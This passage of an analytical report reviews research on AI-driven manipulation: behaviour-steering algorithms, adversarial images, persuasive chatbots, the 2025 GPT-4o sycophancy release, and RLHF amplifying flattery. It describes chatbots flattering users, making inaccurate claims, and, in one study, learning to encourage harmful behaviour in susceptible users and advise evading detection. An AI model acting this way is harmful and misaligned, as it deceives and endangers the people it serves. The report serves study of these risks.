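Dan and Loewenstein had introduced the two-square game as the task for an international competition, where researchers submitted algorithms for placing the 25 rewards on each side. The organisers tested the algorithms on 3,521 people. The entry that produced the largest bias used no trained network. *Using an algorithmic approach to shape human decision-making through attraction to patterns* (Shani-Narkiss, Eitam and Amsalem, 2025) describes this entry as a rule based on the idea that people like regularity.

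Under this rule, every second click on the target side earns a reward at first, then every third, fourth and fifth, and the gaps shrink again toward the end. The pattern stops if the player tries the other side and resumes only when the player comes back. The rule places rewards on the other side when the player seems committed to the target, or leaves them for the last few trials. The 262 people who faced it chose the target 69.8% of the time, almost the same as the 70% that Dezfouli and colleagues had reached with two neural networks. Nobody has compared the two methods on the same people.

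*Behind RaCaS*, an account named after the algorithm, reports that the designers got the idea while trying out earlier schedules on colleagues, who kept remarking that they had figured out the logic. The rule is awkward to classify. The designers chose its click thresholds using a psychological theory, that people enjoy being able to predict what comes next, but the program only counts clicks and contains no model of minds.

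The competition's organisers set out to learn whether mathematical models of choice can shape behaviour better than psychological principles can. In *Behavior engineering using quantitative reinforcement learning models* (2025), they concluded that the mathematical approach was the most successful. That conclusion is hard to reconcile with the success of the rule about regularity, which beat every other entry. Even among the schedules that were fixed in advance, *Behind RaCaS* reports that an intuitive one reached about 64% and did not differ significantly from the winner. Neither approach is therefore clearly better on this task. The advantage of a learned model is that nobody needs to have a good idea first. Dezfouli and colleagues applied the same method to three quite different games.

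The people in the competition lost very little money. Under the winning rule, those who split their choices most evenly found 28 rewards on average and everyone else found 24.6, a difference of about three cents. Shani-Narkiss and colleagues warn that their result may not apply to real decisions. They also cite a meta-analysis of nudges that put the average effect close to zero after correcting for the tendency to publish only positive results.

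### Misleading a trivia team

None of this work compares a behaviour model with a psychological one as a tool for doing harm. *Learning to Lie* (Musaffar, Gokhale and colleagues, 2025) later did, though not under equal conditions. It had 25 teams of three students answer 25 trivia questions with an AI assistant. In each round, the students discussed their answers and divided points among themselves and the assistant according to whom they trusted. The team then scored the points it had given to whoever was right. For ten rounds the assistant gave correct answers 75% of the time, and then, without telling the students, it tried to lower their score.

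To decide when to lie, the assistant needed to predict how its answers would affect the students' trust. For 12 teams it used a psychological model adapted from earlier research, in which trust follows the probability distribution

t ~ Beta(1 + wₛnₛ, 1 + w_f n_f)

nₛ and n_f count the assistant's right and wrong answers, and the weights wₛ and w_f set how strongly people react to each. If both weights are 1, an assistant with seven right answers and three wrong ones has an average trust of 8/12, or 67%. Two more wrong answers lower it to 8/14, or 57%. For the other 13 teams, the assistant used a small neural network that predicted the points directly from the round number, who had been right in that round, and how everyone had done over the previous five rounds.

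Teams that faced the network scored significantly worse than they had before the attack, and significantly worse than teams that faced the psychological model. The attack based on the psychological model also lowered scores, but the drop was not statistically significant (p = 0.12).

The psychological model was less accurate at predicting how students would divide their points than the assumption that they would give everyone an equal share. Musaffar and colleagues suggest that it left out biases that make real trust more complicated. The two attackers also had different objectives, and one planned to the end of the game while the other looked five rounds ahead. The results suggest that a network trained on at most a few dozen teams can be more dangerous than an inaccurate psychological model, but they don't show that models of trust are poor tools for manipulation in general.

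Musaffar and colleagues also wrote part of the assistant's strategy by hand instead of having it learn everything from data. When the assistant lied, it backed the wrong answer of whichever student had been most accurate so far. This was a good choice because the lie then had the support of the team's best player. The students did learn to distrust the assistant, but only after losing points because of it. They also found out the correct answer after every round, and Musaffar and colleagues acknowledge that their method depends on this kind of feedback. A doctor who gets bad advice from an assistant may not learn for months whether it was wrong, which would make the doctor's trust harder to predict but would also give the doctor less reason to withdraw it.

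### Altered photographs

Unlike the software in these games, the software in research on altered photographs had no records of what people do. A vision network assigns a probability to each label in a fixed set, such as "elephant" or "clock". Software can calculate how a small change to each pixel would affect these probabilities and then adjust all the pixels at once to favour a wrong label. Usually, no pixel may change by more than some amount ε on a scale from 0 to 255. The network may then assign a high probability to "clock" when a person still sees an elephant with some faint noise.

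*Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception* (Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues, 2023) tested whether the noise also affects people. In one experiment, 389 people looked at two versions of the same photograph for as long as they liked. For example, one version of an omelette photograph might contain changes that push networks toward "cat", and the other might contain changes that push them toward "truck". In some blocks of trials, viewers chose which version looked more like a cat, and in others, which looked more like a truck. Because both questions used the same pair, a viewer who simply chose the sharper picture would have shown no overall bias.

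At the faintest setting, ε = 2, people chose the version that the networks favoured 52% of the time, against 50% for guessing. A vision network not used to make the images chose it 85.3% of the time. The effect on people grew with ε and averaged five to seven percentage points above chance across all settings up to 16. Two similar experiments, with 389 and 396 people, also found a small bias in the predicted direction. When Veerabadran and colleagues showed a single altered image and asked what it was, viewers still made few mistakes, even at ε = 16.

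A rate of 52% means 20 more choices per 1,000 than guessing would produce, which is nothing to worry about for one viewer. Veerabadran and colleagues are more concerned about the total effect, because software can alter millions of images automatically. They add that they tested whether a picture looks more like a cat, and that nobody yet knew whether the same method could make a politician look more trustworthy.

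The result is important because the networks had learned only to label photographs. Veerabadran and colleagues think that people and networks pick up the same subtle statistical patterns in natural images. They doubt that the networks work because their layout resembles the brain's, since a network with a very different layout produced images that people found even more convincing. Whether an image classifier counts as a human model depends on how people use it. When someone uses it to work out which pixels will sway a viewer, it functions as an implicit model of human sensory response, which is a physical model in the sense used here, even though an engineer would say that the classifier contains no human models.

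Dujmović, Malhotra and Bowers (2020), in *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?*, had earlier been much more sceptical that people and networks resemble each other. They mostly studied a different kind of image, patterns or static that look like nothing in particular but that a network confidently labels as, say, a penguin. Zhou and Firestone (2019) had reported that about 90% of participants agreed with the network more often than chance when they picked one of 48 labels for each image. Dujmović and colleagues recalculated the result and found that the average participant agreed with the network on about 10% of the images, where chance would give 2%. None of the 335 participants agreed with it on half of the images. Under the original way of counting, 45% of participants would have appeared to agree with the network even if they had been blindfolded.

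Dujmović and colleagues then ran five experiments. When people chose between the network's label and three others drawn at random from a list, they agreed with the network 49.8% of the time, where chance was 25%. When all four labels fitted the picture's obvious features, agreement fell to 28.5%. For example, the network called a bright orange curve a volcano, and the other options included a table lamp. With random alternatives, people had apparently used colour and shape to rule out labels that clearly didn't fit. On images of static that the networks labelled confidently, people agreed with them no more often than expected by chance.

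These findings came first and do not test the later experiments directly. The two sets of results are also more compatible than they may seem. Dujmović and colleagues discuss another study of briefly flashed photographs that had found a small bias, and they accept that people make some use of the features that fool networks, but they object to the claim that people and networks recognise objects in a similar way. Someone could influence viewers even if that claim were false, as long as they found some images that work. The choice of image clearly matters a great deal.

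### Models of brain response

A more direct approach is to train a network on brain recordings. Veerabadran and colleagues describe a 2020 study by Yuan and co-workers, who trained a network to reproduce the responses of face-responsive neurons in macaque monkeys. They then used the network to compute changes that would push pictures toward a chosen category. Both monkeys and people responded to the altered pictures as the network predicted. However, the changes were obvious, and a person could have guessed how someone else would classify the altered pictures.

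Other researchers have used such models to control neural activity itself. In 2019, Bashivan, Kar and DiCarlo used computed images to control the activity of neurons in the visual system of monkeys. In 2024, Tuckute and co-workers used a model of brain response to choose sentences that would raise or lower activity in the language regions of the human brain.

Both count as physical models, because they predict a measurable response of tissue. This seems unproblematic for vision, but the language model is a harder case. The activity it predicts is part of how a person understands a sentence, and a designer might well have wanted to exclude that along with beliefs. But raising activity in a region is very different from putting a particular thought there. A sentence may produce a strong response because it is odd or hard to follow, whether or not the reader believes it.

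### Centaur

Dezfouli and colleagues needed a new network for each game. Centaur is an attempt to cover them all with one model. Researchers built it by fine-tuning a language model on records of people's choices in many psychology experiments. *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition*, the 2025 paper that introduced Centaur, criticizes most theories of the mind for handling only one kind of problem. Prospect theory, for example, describes how people choose between risky options but not how they learn or plan.

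Critics dispute that Centaur is a model of cognition. *Not Even Wrong* (2025) calls it a step toward a "model of behavior *sans* cognition", because it predicts what people do without proposing a mechanism. The paper adds that Centaur could probably fit any data with some statistical regularity, whether or not it came from humans. On this account, Centaur is a very general behaviour model in this report's terms.

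*Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) examines the claim on the two-step task, a standard test of planning. In one version, the left door usually leads to a red room and the right door to a blue one, but occasionally they swap. Suppose a player takes the left door, ends up in the blue room because of a swap, and finds money there. A player who repeats whatever paid off will take the left door again, while one who plans will take the right door, since it usually leads to the blue room. Real people range between these two strategies, with most close to one or the other.

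When Centaur plays the game by itself, it reproduces this spread. It also predicts real players' choices with an average error of 0.51 on the same logarithmic measure that Dezfouli and colleagues used in training. This is equivalent to giving each choice players made a probability of about 60%, compared with 50% for guessing between two options. But *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* objects that Centaur has no explicit mechanism for working out where a door is likely to lead. Its mixture of planning and non-planning behavior is weaker evidence of planning than it looks, because imitating the records of both kinds of player would produce the same mixture.

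The dispute about Centaur may matter for manipulation, because an adversary deliberately pushes people into situations that rarely occur in ordinary records, and a predictor that has only learned regularities may fail there. Dezfouli and colleagues recognised this problem and kept their networks small partly to avoid it. The adversary in the two-square game exploited people's habits without any account of where the habits came from, and a more general predictor would save an attacker from training a new one for every task. But if the critics are right that Centaur has no mechanism, it could predict ordinary experiments very well and still predict poorly what people do when someone is trying to trick them.

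A predictor of this kind is also limited by what its records contain. Someone who clicks on the left square 70 times has not formed any lasting belief about left squares. Software that learns only from clicks cannot detect whether it has changed a person's mind, so an attacker who wanted to change opinions would need records of people's opinions, which are most simply collected by talking to them.

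## Chatbot persuasion and the value of knowing the individual

A chatbot can learn a person's opinions and argue against them in the same conversation. A profile listing the person's age, politics, personality or stated views might make the chatbot more persuasive by helping it pick the arguments most likely to work on that person. Experimenters can test this by giving the chatbot a profile in some conversations but not others and comparing how much people's opinions change.

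### What a profile adds

*The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest test of this kind. In three experiments, 76,977 adults in the UK exchanged messages with one of 19 language models, each instructed to persuade the person of a given stance on one of 707 political issues. The conversations lasted nine minutes on average, and people rated their agreement with the stance from 0 to 100 before and after. The persuasive effect is the difference in final ratings between these people and a control group that had no persuasive conversation. If the persuasion group ends at 58 and the control group at 50, the effect is 8 percentage points (pp).

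The experiments personalized the conversations in three ways. The simplest added the person's initial rating, and their written reasons for it, to the chatbot's instructions. The second fine-tuned models on earlier conversations, about half of which came with those answers and nine further facts, such as the person's age, party and trust in AI. The third used a reward model, here a second network that predicts how much a reply will shift someone's opinion. The chatbot drafted at least 12 replies at every turn and sent the one that the reward model scored highest. In half of the conversations, the reward model also received the person's profile.

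Averaged over all three methods, personalization added 0.43 pp (95% confidence interval 0.22 to 0.64) to an effect of 8.5 pp, and no single method added more than 1 pp. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues point out that effects this small can matter when a campaign reaches many people. But the gain was only a twentieth of the chatbots' effect without a profile, and most of the other changes in the same experiments added far more.

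| Change | Gain in persuasion (pp) |
|---|---|
| Adding a profile of the person | 0.43 |
| Adding a reward model to commercial models | 0.63 |
| Using ten times as much computing power in the initial training | 1.59 |
| Telling the model to argue with facts and evidence | 2.29 |
| Adding a reward model to open models | 2.32 |
| Having a conversation instead of showing a 200-word message | 2.94 (GPT-4o), 3.60 (GPT-4.5) |
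| Using the March 2025 version of GPT-4o instead of the August 2024 version | 3.50 |

The two versions of GPT-4o were the same size and differed only in what OpenAI did after the initial training. The reward model may have helped commercial models less because their drafts were more alike, so the reward model had less to choose from.

### Facts and psychological strategies

Each conversation also used one of eight instructions, picked at random. The plainest, which was just to be as persuasive as possible, moved opinions by 8.3 pp. An instruction to supply facts and evidence did best, at 10.6 pp. Moral reframing, which ties a policy to values the listener already holds, did significantly worse than the plain instruction. So did deep canvassing, in which the persuader first asks about the other person's views and listens to them.

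These two strategies rely heavily on understanding the listener, so their poor results are surprising if chatbots persuade by understanding minds. The models may just have carried them out badly. Deep canvassing also takes time, since a chatbot that spends three of its seven turns asking questions has only four left to make its case.

Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues think that the amount of information explains much of the pattern. They counted the checkable claims in each conversation and found that instructions that produced more claims were also more persuasive, by about 0.3 pp per extra claim. At that rate, ten more claims would increase persuasion about seven times as much as a profile does. But the rate comes from comparing only eight instructions, which also differ in other ways.

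Models were less accurate under the conditions that made them more persuasive. When the March 2025 version of GPT-4o was instructed to supply facts, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under the other instructions. The reward model that made open models more persuasive also lowered their share of accurate claims by 2.2 percentage points. But the false claims don't seem to have made the models more persuasive. When the experimenters told one model to make up facts, it made more false claims but was no more persuasive. Accuracy may have fallen because a model that has to find 25 claims for one conversation runs out of well-supported ones.

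Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues estimated that the most persuasive combinations of model, training and instructions had an average effect of 15.9 percentage points, and 26.1 points among people who initially disagreed. About 30% of the claims in those conversations were inaccurate.

### Debaters and fundraisers

Skilled human persuaders supposedly read the other person well, so comparing them with chatbots is another way to find out how much that ability helps. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, analysed 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people. The AI persuaders were commercial models such as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4. In the experiments on opinions, the models received the instruction that had worked best in 2025, which was to provide information, and the paper mentions no profile of the person.

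The human side included 56 elite debaters. Each had reached at least the semifinals of a leading international contest, and four were world champions. They chose the issues, spent an average of eight paid hours researching them and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. The AI still moved opinions 4.6 percentage points further than they did, or 6.0 points further in a comparison using only the experiment they took part in. It beat ordinary crowd workers by 8.2 points and the winners of an online persuasion tournament by 5.6 points.

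Forty-three of the debaters then came back for about eight hours of coaching. They could practise against the AI, see how much each of their earlier conversations had persuaded the other person, and look up what the AI would have written at any point in those conversations. Coaching did not significantly improve their results, and the AI was still 4.1 percentage points ahead.

The AI wrote 294 words per reply and answered in under a second, while the debaters averaged 54 words and took 95 seconds. So in another condition, the experimenters made the AI write about 55 words per reply and take about 92 seconds. Its lead over the coached debaters fell from 4.1 percentage points to 0.0, with a confidence interval from −1.7 to 1.6. Checkable claims per conversation fell from about 37 to about 12.

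The slower AI had the same training and could still read everything the other person wrote. If it had been winning because it understood people better than the debaters did, it should have kept some of its lead. This isn't conclusive, because 55 words also leave less room to respond to what someone has said. People's ratings of the AI fit the explanation based on information, but not perfectly. With the limits in place, they rated the strength of its arguments and how much they had learned about 12 points lower, and the feeling of being understood about 7 points lower. The experimenters also changed speed and length together, so the result doesn't show which mattered.

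The last experiment measured donations. Eighteen canvassers from a British fundraising company competed with Claude Opus 4.6 to raise money for Save the Children, a charity for which the company had raised £824,297 between 2016 and 2023. After the conversation, people decided how much of a £1 bonus to donate. Compared with a conversation on a neutral topic, the canvassers raised the average donation by 6.6 pence and the AI by 21.3 pence, more than three times as much.

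It is less clear that facts explain this result. The AI had instructions to describe concretely what donations achieve, but people rated it above the canvassers on all seven tactics in a questionnaire. The gaps were widest for getting people to plan how they would act and for leading them from small commitments to larger ones. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues warn that someone who feels convinced may rate everything highly. They also cite earlier research in which information-heavy conversations were less effective at getting people to take political action.

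Most of the effects wore off. When the team contacted people again in September 2026, typically ten months after a conversation about policy, the AI's effect on their opinions had dropped from 12.9 to 1.9 pp. The effect of the human persuaders had dropped from 7.3 to 0.4 pp, which is indistinguishable from zero. People who had talked about Save the Children received another £1, and neither the AI nor the canvassers detectably affected what they did with it.

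### Studies that found larger effects of personal data

Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2025), in *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4*, appeared to find a much larger effect of personal data. They had 900 people in the United States debate either another participant or GPT-4 for about ten minutes on a question such as whether students should wear school uniforms. In some debates, the opponent received the person's gender, age, ethnicity, education, employment status and political affiliation.

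When GPT-4 had personal data about the person it was debating, that person's odds of ending up in closer agreement with it were 81.2% higher than in a debate with a human who had no such data. Without the data, the odds were 21.9% higher, a difference that could be due to chance. Human debaters did no better with the data than without it. *Lies, Damned Lies, and Distributional Language Statistics* (2024), a review of research on persuasion by language models, took an earlier version of these results to suggest that personalization was crucial.

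That conclusion doesn't follow, because both percentages compare GPT-4 with humans. One can be statistically significant and the other not, even if GPT-4 with the data is hardly better than GPT-4 without it. The article also compared the two versions of GPT-4 directly and reported a significant difference (p = 0.04), but this was a calculation error. *Author Correction* (Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2026) reports that the data raised the odds by 48.7%, with a confidence interval from −2.9% to +127.6% (p = 0.07).

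If half of the people debating GPT-4 end up above some level of agreement when it lacks their personal data, that interval means the share could be anywhere from 49% to 69% when it has the data. The experiment is therefore compatible with personal data being either useless or very valuable. There were only 150 debates in each of these two conditions. Salvi and colleagues now advise caution about crediting the advantage to personalization alone.

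Other positive results come from messages matched to personality. *The potential of generative AI for personalized persuasion at scale* (Matz, Teeny and colleagues, 2024) reports four studies, with 1,788 people in total, in which messages ChatGPT wrote to fit the reader's psychological profile had significantly more influence than messages that weren't personalized. Simchon, Edwards and Lewandowsky found the same for AI-written political advertisements matched to the reader's personality, though *Effects of Personality- and Opinion-Alignment in Human-AI Interaction* (2025) describes the individual effects as small.

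In *Evaluating the persuasive influence of political microtargeting with large language models*, on the other hand, Hackenburg and Margetts found no advantage when GPT-4 tailored political messages to people's demographic attributes. Using more or different attributes did not change this result. Teeny and Matz warned against concluding that AI cannot make personalized persuasion more effective. Hackenburg and Margetts (2024) agreed in *Reply to Teeny and Matz*, and noted that they had themselves expected later experiments to find an advantage.

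| Study | What the AI knew about the person | Format | Effect of that knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matz and colleagues | Psychological profile | Single message | Significantly more influence |
| Hackenburg and Margetts | Demographic attributes | Single message | No detectable gain |
| Salvi and colleagues | Six demographic facts | Debate, with one or two sentences per turn from GPT-4 | Odds up 48.7%, not significant |
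| Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues | Stated opinion and reasons, in some conditions with nine further facts | Conversation of about seven turns | 0.43 pp |

Studies may disagree partly because they use different kinds of personal data. A personality profile could be more useful than a list of demographic facts, since two women of 45 with the same degree can respond to different appeals. The quality of the generic message used for comparison also matters. *Sensed but Not Told* (2026) describes the evidence as split, with large studies finding that tailoring adds little to a strong generic prompt. The same profile would look more valuable compared with a weak generic message.

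Message length is another possible reason. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues suggest that a persuader who makes more claims may be more likely to include the argument a particular person is most open to. Suppose there are 40 arguments for a new bus lane, and a shopkeeper cares about only two of them. A chatbot that makes 12 of the arguments at random has a 52% chance of including at least one of those two. If it makes 37, the chance is 99.6%. A profile that identifies the right argument would help a lot if the chatbot were limited to one or two sentences, as GPT-4 was in the debates run by Salvi and colleagues, but hardly at all if it could make nearly all the arguments. An experiment that varied both the profile and message length could test this.

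*Sensed but Not Told* describes experiments on charitable giving in which researchers varied a chatbot's emotional language and the personality it expressed. This changed how much people trusted the chatbot and how empathetic they found it, but had no consistent effect on what they gave. *Prosocial Persuasion at Scale?* (2026) compared charity appeals by a language model and by human writers, some generic, some personalized and some personalized for the wrong kind of person. The last group serves as a control, because if those appeals work as well as correctly personalized ones, accurate knowledge of the reader is not what makes them work. The model's appeals outperformed the human ones across the levels of personalization, so its advantage did not depend on having a correct profile.

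### What a chatbot learns without a profile

A chatbot without a profile of a person can still learn a good deal about them from what they write. In a conversation about the bus lane, the shopkeeper may begin by writing that his customers come by car, which is more useful for persuading him than his age and party would be. The simplest profile used by Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues consisted of the person's opinion and the reasons for it, which many people would give in their first reply anyway. Chen and colleagues edited a chatbot's internal activity, and their results also suggest that models act on attributes they have inferred from a user's wording.

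The reward model is clearly a psychological model of an individual, because it predicted changes in a person's belief from the conversation so far, whether or not it had a profile. It also takes the system's own messages as an input, like the earlier model that predicted how drivers respond to different traffic signs. A ban on human models of that kind would exclude it, but the open models in the experiment moved opinions by 7.3 percentage points without it.

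All of the chatbots had also learned from huge amounts of human writing, which contains plenty of information about what people in general find convincing. The 0.43 pp figure therefore measures how much an explicit profile adds when a system already has this general knowledge and can read the person's replies. It provides little evidence about how persuasive a system with no psychological knowledge would be.

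The figure could be small because people mostly respond to the same arguments, or because the chatbot had already learned what it needed from the conversation. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues favour the first explanation, since personalization can only help if different messages work on different people. The earlier result from Hackenburg and Margetts supports it. A chatbot that writes a single message gets no replies to learn from, so a profile should have been especially useful there, but it didn't help. Hackenburg and Margetts also suggested, however, that GPT-4 may have been wrong about what demographic groups believe, in which case the profile would have misled it. The positive results with personality profiles are harder to explain if everyone responds alike, at least outside political issues.

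The experiments also do not show how much a chatbot gains from reading replies. The gain of about 3 percentage points from having a conversation includes any benefit from reading them, but a conversation also gives people more text and holds their attention for longer. A better test would compare an ordinary chatbot with one that sends just as many words and claims but never sees the replies. Measuring the value of general knowledge about people is harder, because researchers would first have to remove that knowledge from the model.

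Designers can easily withhold profiles to limit what an AI knows about people, but this looks like a weak way to prevent manipulation because it would hardly reduce a chatbot's influence. The limits on speed and length in the 2026 experiments cut the AI's effect by 4.2 percentage points, about ten times as much as a profile had added in 2025. Those limits also didn't require anyone to decide what counts as a model of a mind.

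### Facts, falsehoods and manipulation

Manipulation works by bypassing or exploiting a person's judgement, so a large effect on opinions is not in itself evidence of it. If a chatbot tells someone that a bus lane would shorten their journey from 40 minutes to 25, and they support it for that reason, they have used their judgement. The argument would be just as good if the chatbot knew nothing about them.

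False claims complicate this. If the journey would really take 38 minutes, the reader has reasoned sensibly from a false premise. A chatbot that gives the wrong number because its information is out of date has misinformed the reader, much as a misprinted timetable would. That can do serious harm, but it doesn't bypass the reader's judgement. If the operator has told the chatbot to invent numbers, however, that is deception, which Akbulut and colleagues class as a form of manipulation.

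Some features of these conversations come closer to manipulation, even without an intention to deceive. An AI that makes 37 claims in a 14-minute conversation makes one every 23 seconds, and nobody can check claims at that rate. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues found that people could hardly tell when they were being misled, since the share of false claims was almost unrelated to whether people thought their partner had made things up (r = 0.05). They also suggest that people may treat the number of arguments as a sign of a strong case. If so, the AI is exploiting a mental shortcut, and the quality of its reasons matters less than it seems to.

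The reward model is also a concern because it ranks replies by how much they will change the person's view, regardless of whether they are true. Under Carroll and colleagues' definition, this could count as manipulation even if every sentence is accurate, because the system selects replies for their effect and the person cannot see this.

The follow-up in September 2026 gives some evidence that the AI did not mainly overwhelm people. Opinions formed without much thought tend to fade faster, so if it had, its effect should have faded faster than that of the human persuaders. Instead, 14% of the AI's effect remained, compared with 5% of the humans'. The comparison is weak because so little of either effect was left. A stronger test would give people a day to look things up with a search engine before asking for their opinion again. The part of the chatbot's effect that came from good reasons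 should mostly survive, while the part that came from false claims or sheer volume should shrink.

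## The 2025 GPT-4o update and the detection of distressed users

Companies that run chatbots rarely measure how far each reply moves a user's opinion. Recording whether users approve of the reply is much easier. In April 2025 OpenAI added such records to the training of GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, and released a version that flattered users so heavily that the company withdrew it within days. Thumbs-up ratings from many users give an aggregate measure of how much people like a product, but they don't show what any one person believes or feels.

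### The release and the withdrawal

OpenAI gave two accounts of what went wrong. In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company said it had focused too much on short-term feedback. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the training in more detail. Sycophancy here means telling people what they want to hear, by flattering them or agreeing when they are wrong.

After a model has learned from text, OpenAI has it write replies to prompts, scores the replies on several reward signals and adjusts the model to make high-scoring replies more likely. The signals cover, among other things, whether a reply is correct, helpful and safe, and whether users like it. The April update combined changes involving feedback, memory of earlier chats and fresher data, each of which had looked beneficial when tested alone. One change added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down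 ratings. OpenAI's early assessment was that the changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. OpenAI had also seen memory make sycophancy worse in some cases, but had no evidence that it did so broadly.

The update did well on OpenAI's offline tests, which use fixed sets of prompts. It also did well in an A/B test, in which a small number of users got the new version and OpenAI compared ratings, preferences and usage. None of the tests before release measured sycophancy. Some expert testers said that the model "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI trusted the positive signals from users and released the update. OpenAI later called this the wrong decision.

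OpenAI began rolling out the update on Thursday, April 24, 2025, and finished the next day. By Sunday it could see a problem with the model's behavior. It changed the system prompt that night and on Monday began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. According to OpenAI, the withdrawn model had validated people's doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

OpenAI wrote that its testers had not explicitly flagged sycophancy, but a New York Times investigation suggests a clearer warning. According to the version in Khaleej Times, *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone found the model too eager to validate users and keep them talking. Three employees said the team had set up a Slack channel to discuss the problem, and four said users in the trial were more likely to come back daily. The employees'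 account is anonymous and hard to reconcile with OpenAI's.

The thumbs ratings can't be the only cause either. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report in their investigation that OpenAI's leaders were already getting puzzling emails in March from people who said ChatGPT understood them as no person ever had. The Decoder adds that the restored March version also had sycophancy problems.

The trial was a poor check because it measured much the same thing as the new reward. If training teaches a model to earn approval by flattery, a trial that measures approval will record an improvement. Kumar and Garrabrant feared this loss of independence in their transit example. Here, though, nobody had to give the system a model of its auditors, because the auditors were a sample of the users whose approval it had learned to win.

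### From average approval to flattery

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) work out how this happens in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) usually starts by asking people which of two replies they prefer. A reward model learns to give higher scores to the replies people tend to choose, and the chatbot then learns to write replies that score well.

Suppose users often state a false belief, and the chatbot currently agrees with it 20% of the time and corrects it 80% of the time. When people compare the two kinds of reply, 60% prefer agreement. Under the standard statistical model of such choices, the reward for agreeing exceeds the reward for correcting by

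gap = ln(0.6 / 0.4) = 0.405

If every agreeing reply gets the same reward and every correction gets the same lower one, ideal training changes the chatbot's odds of agreeing to

new odds = old odds × e^(β × gap)

where β measures how strongly training pursues reward, as opposed to keeping the chatbot close to where it started. The old odds are 20 to 80, or 0.25. At β = 1, the chatbot agrees 27% of the time. At β = 5 it agrees 65% of the time, and at β = 10, 94%. A modest preference among raters has become nearly universal behaviour, although the calculation contains nothing about why anyone likes agreement.

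Weak training can make a chatbot less sycophantic even when raters usually prefer agreement, because strong objections to a few terrible replies can outweigh mild liking for many others. For example, if raters prefer the agreeing reply by 60 to 40 in nine pairs but reject it by 99 to 1 in a tenth, the average reward gap is slightly negative, and weak training reduces sycophancy.

Combining rewards works similarly. Suppose the primary signal scores a correction one point above agreement, and the thumbs-up/thumbs-down signal scores agreement two points above a correction. With weights of 80% and 20%, the correction scores 0.4 points higher overall. With weights of 60% and 40%, agreement scores 0.2 points higher, and further training pushes the chatbot toward it. OpenAI's accounts do not give the real weights, but the example shows how adding a useful signal could make a chatbot more agreeable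 without anyone deciding to reward flattery.

Shapira and colleagues tested the mechanism on factual questions in which the user suggested a wrong answer or challenged a right one. For each prompt they generated 64 replies that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected them, and scored the replies with publicly available reward models. Agreement scored higher on average on roughly 30 to 40% of the prompts. They then had a chatbot write several replies and kept the highest-scoring one, much as in the persuasion experiments. Choosing from more replies made the result more sycophantic on prompts where agreement scored higher and less sycophantic on the rest. Optimizing a chatbot for approval can thus improve or damage it, depending on what raters reward.

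Shapira and colleagues also conjecture, but have not tested, that the bias is worse when the person who wrote the prompt rates the reply, because that person may believe the mistaken claim in the prompt. A thumbs-up in ChatGPT is a rating of this kind.

### What the chatbot already knew

An average of ratings is not sufficient to produce manipulation. To agree with someone, a chatbot has to work out what that person thinks, which it doesn't need to do to call every question brilliant. GPT-4o had learned from text how to work out what people think before it was trained on any ratings. Training on approval makes some replies more common, but in the formula above, if the odds that a chatbot agrees with a false belief start at zero, no reward can raise them.

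The aggregate measure therefore selected among abilities that an implicit psychological model had already supplied. As in the persuasion trials, nobody can separate the two influences without removing what the chatbot knows about people, which would leave it barely able to hold a conversation. Dezfouli and colleagues' adversary comes closer to isolating the aggregate influence, since it steered people's clicks with a network trained only on records of choices, but that network was not asked to comfort anyone or discuss a marriage.

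The proposed repair also depends on a model of the user's beliefs. Shapira and colleagues show that subtracting a suitable penalty from the reward for agreeing with false beliefs stops training from increasing sycophancy, with the smallest possible change to the trained chatbot. In the example, a penalty of 0.405 would exactly cancel the gap. To apply the penalty, developers need software that can tell what the user believes, often from hints, and whether a reply endorses it. Without psychological models, the ratings would still be biased, and developers could not correct the bias this way.

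### Targeting the most susceptible users

An average can also hide harm to a small group of users. Suppose 20 users in 1,000 approve of harmful encouragement. A new version gives it to them, which raises their approval from 50% to 90%, and treats the other 980 as before. Average approval rises by 0.8 percentage points, so the product looks slightly better to the company.

Months before the GPT-4o update, *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) found that training could produce this pattern. The researchers started with a small open chatbot from Meta that already had safety training. Other language models played the users and rated its replies from 1 to 10. The researchers treated the top sixteenth of conversations as thumbs-ups and the bottom sixteenth as thumbs-downs, trained the chatbot on them, then collected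 new conversations and repeated the process.

In one setting, users described problems such as gambling or drinking to a chatbot acting as a therapist. When all users rewarded replies that encouraged harmful behavior, the chatbot soon learned to give them. It told a pharmacist with a lottery habit that her plan to sell medication from work was clever, and advised her on how to avoid getting caught. Williams and colleagues then had only 2% of users reward such replies. The chatbot learned to encourage these users' harmful behavior while behaving properly with nearly everyone else.

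In the first tests, a short profile in the chatbot's memory described susceptible users as gullible or overdependent. Williams and colleagues removed these descriptions in further tests, in which half of the users were susceptible. When the profiles differed only in favourite colour, red for susceptible users and blue for the rest, the chatbot learned the harmful behaviour faster than it had from descriptions of gullibility. When both groups began with identical messages, it learned to tell them apart imperfectly during the conversation, and behaved harmfully in 75% of conversations with susceptible users and 20% of those with the others.

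The colour result matters for any plan to keep models of minds out of an AI. A preference for red was enough for the AI to target its behaviour at particular users because it predicted approval, even though it doesn't describe a mental weakness. In persuasion trials, a profile added little to a chatbot's average effect, but here it determined which users were harmed, which an average would not show.

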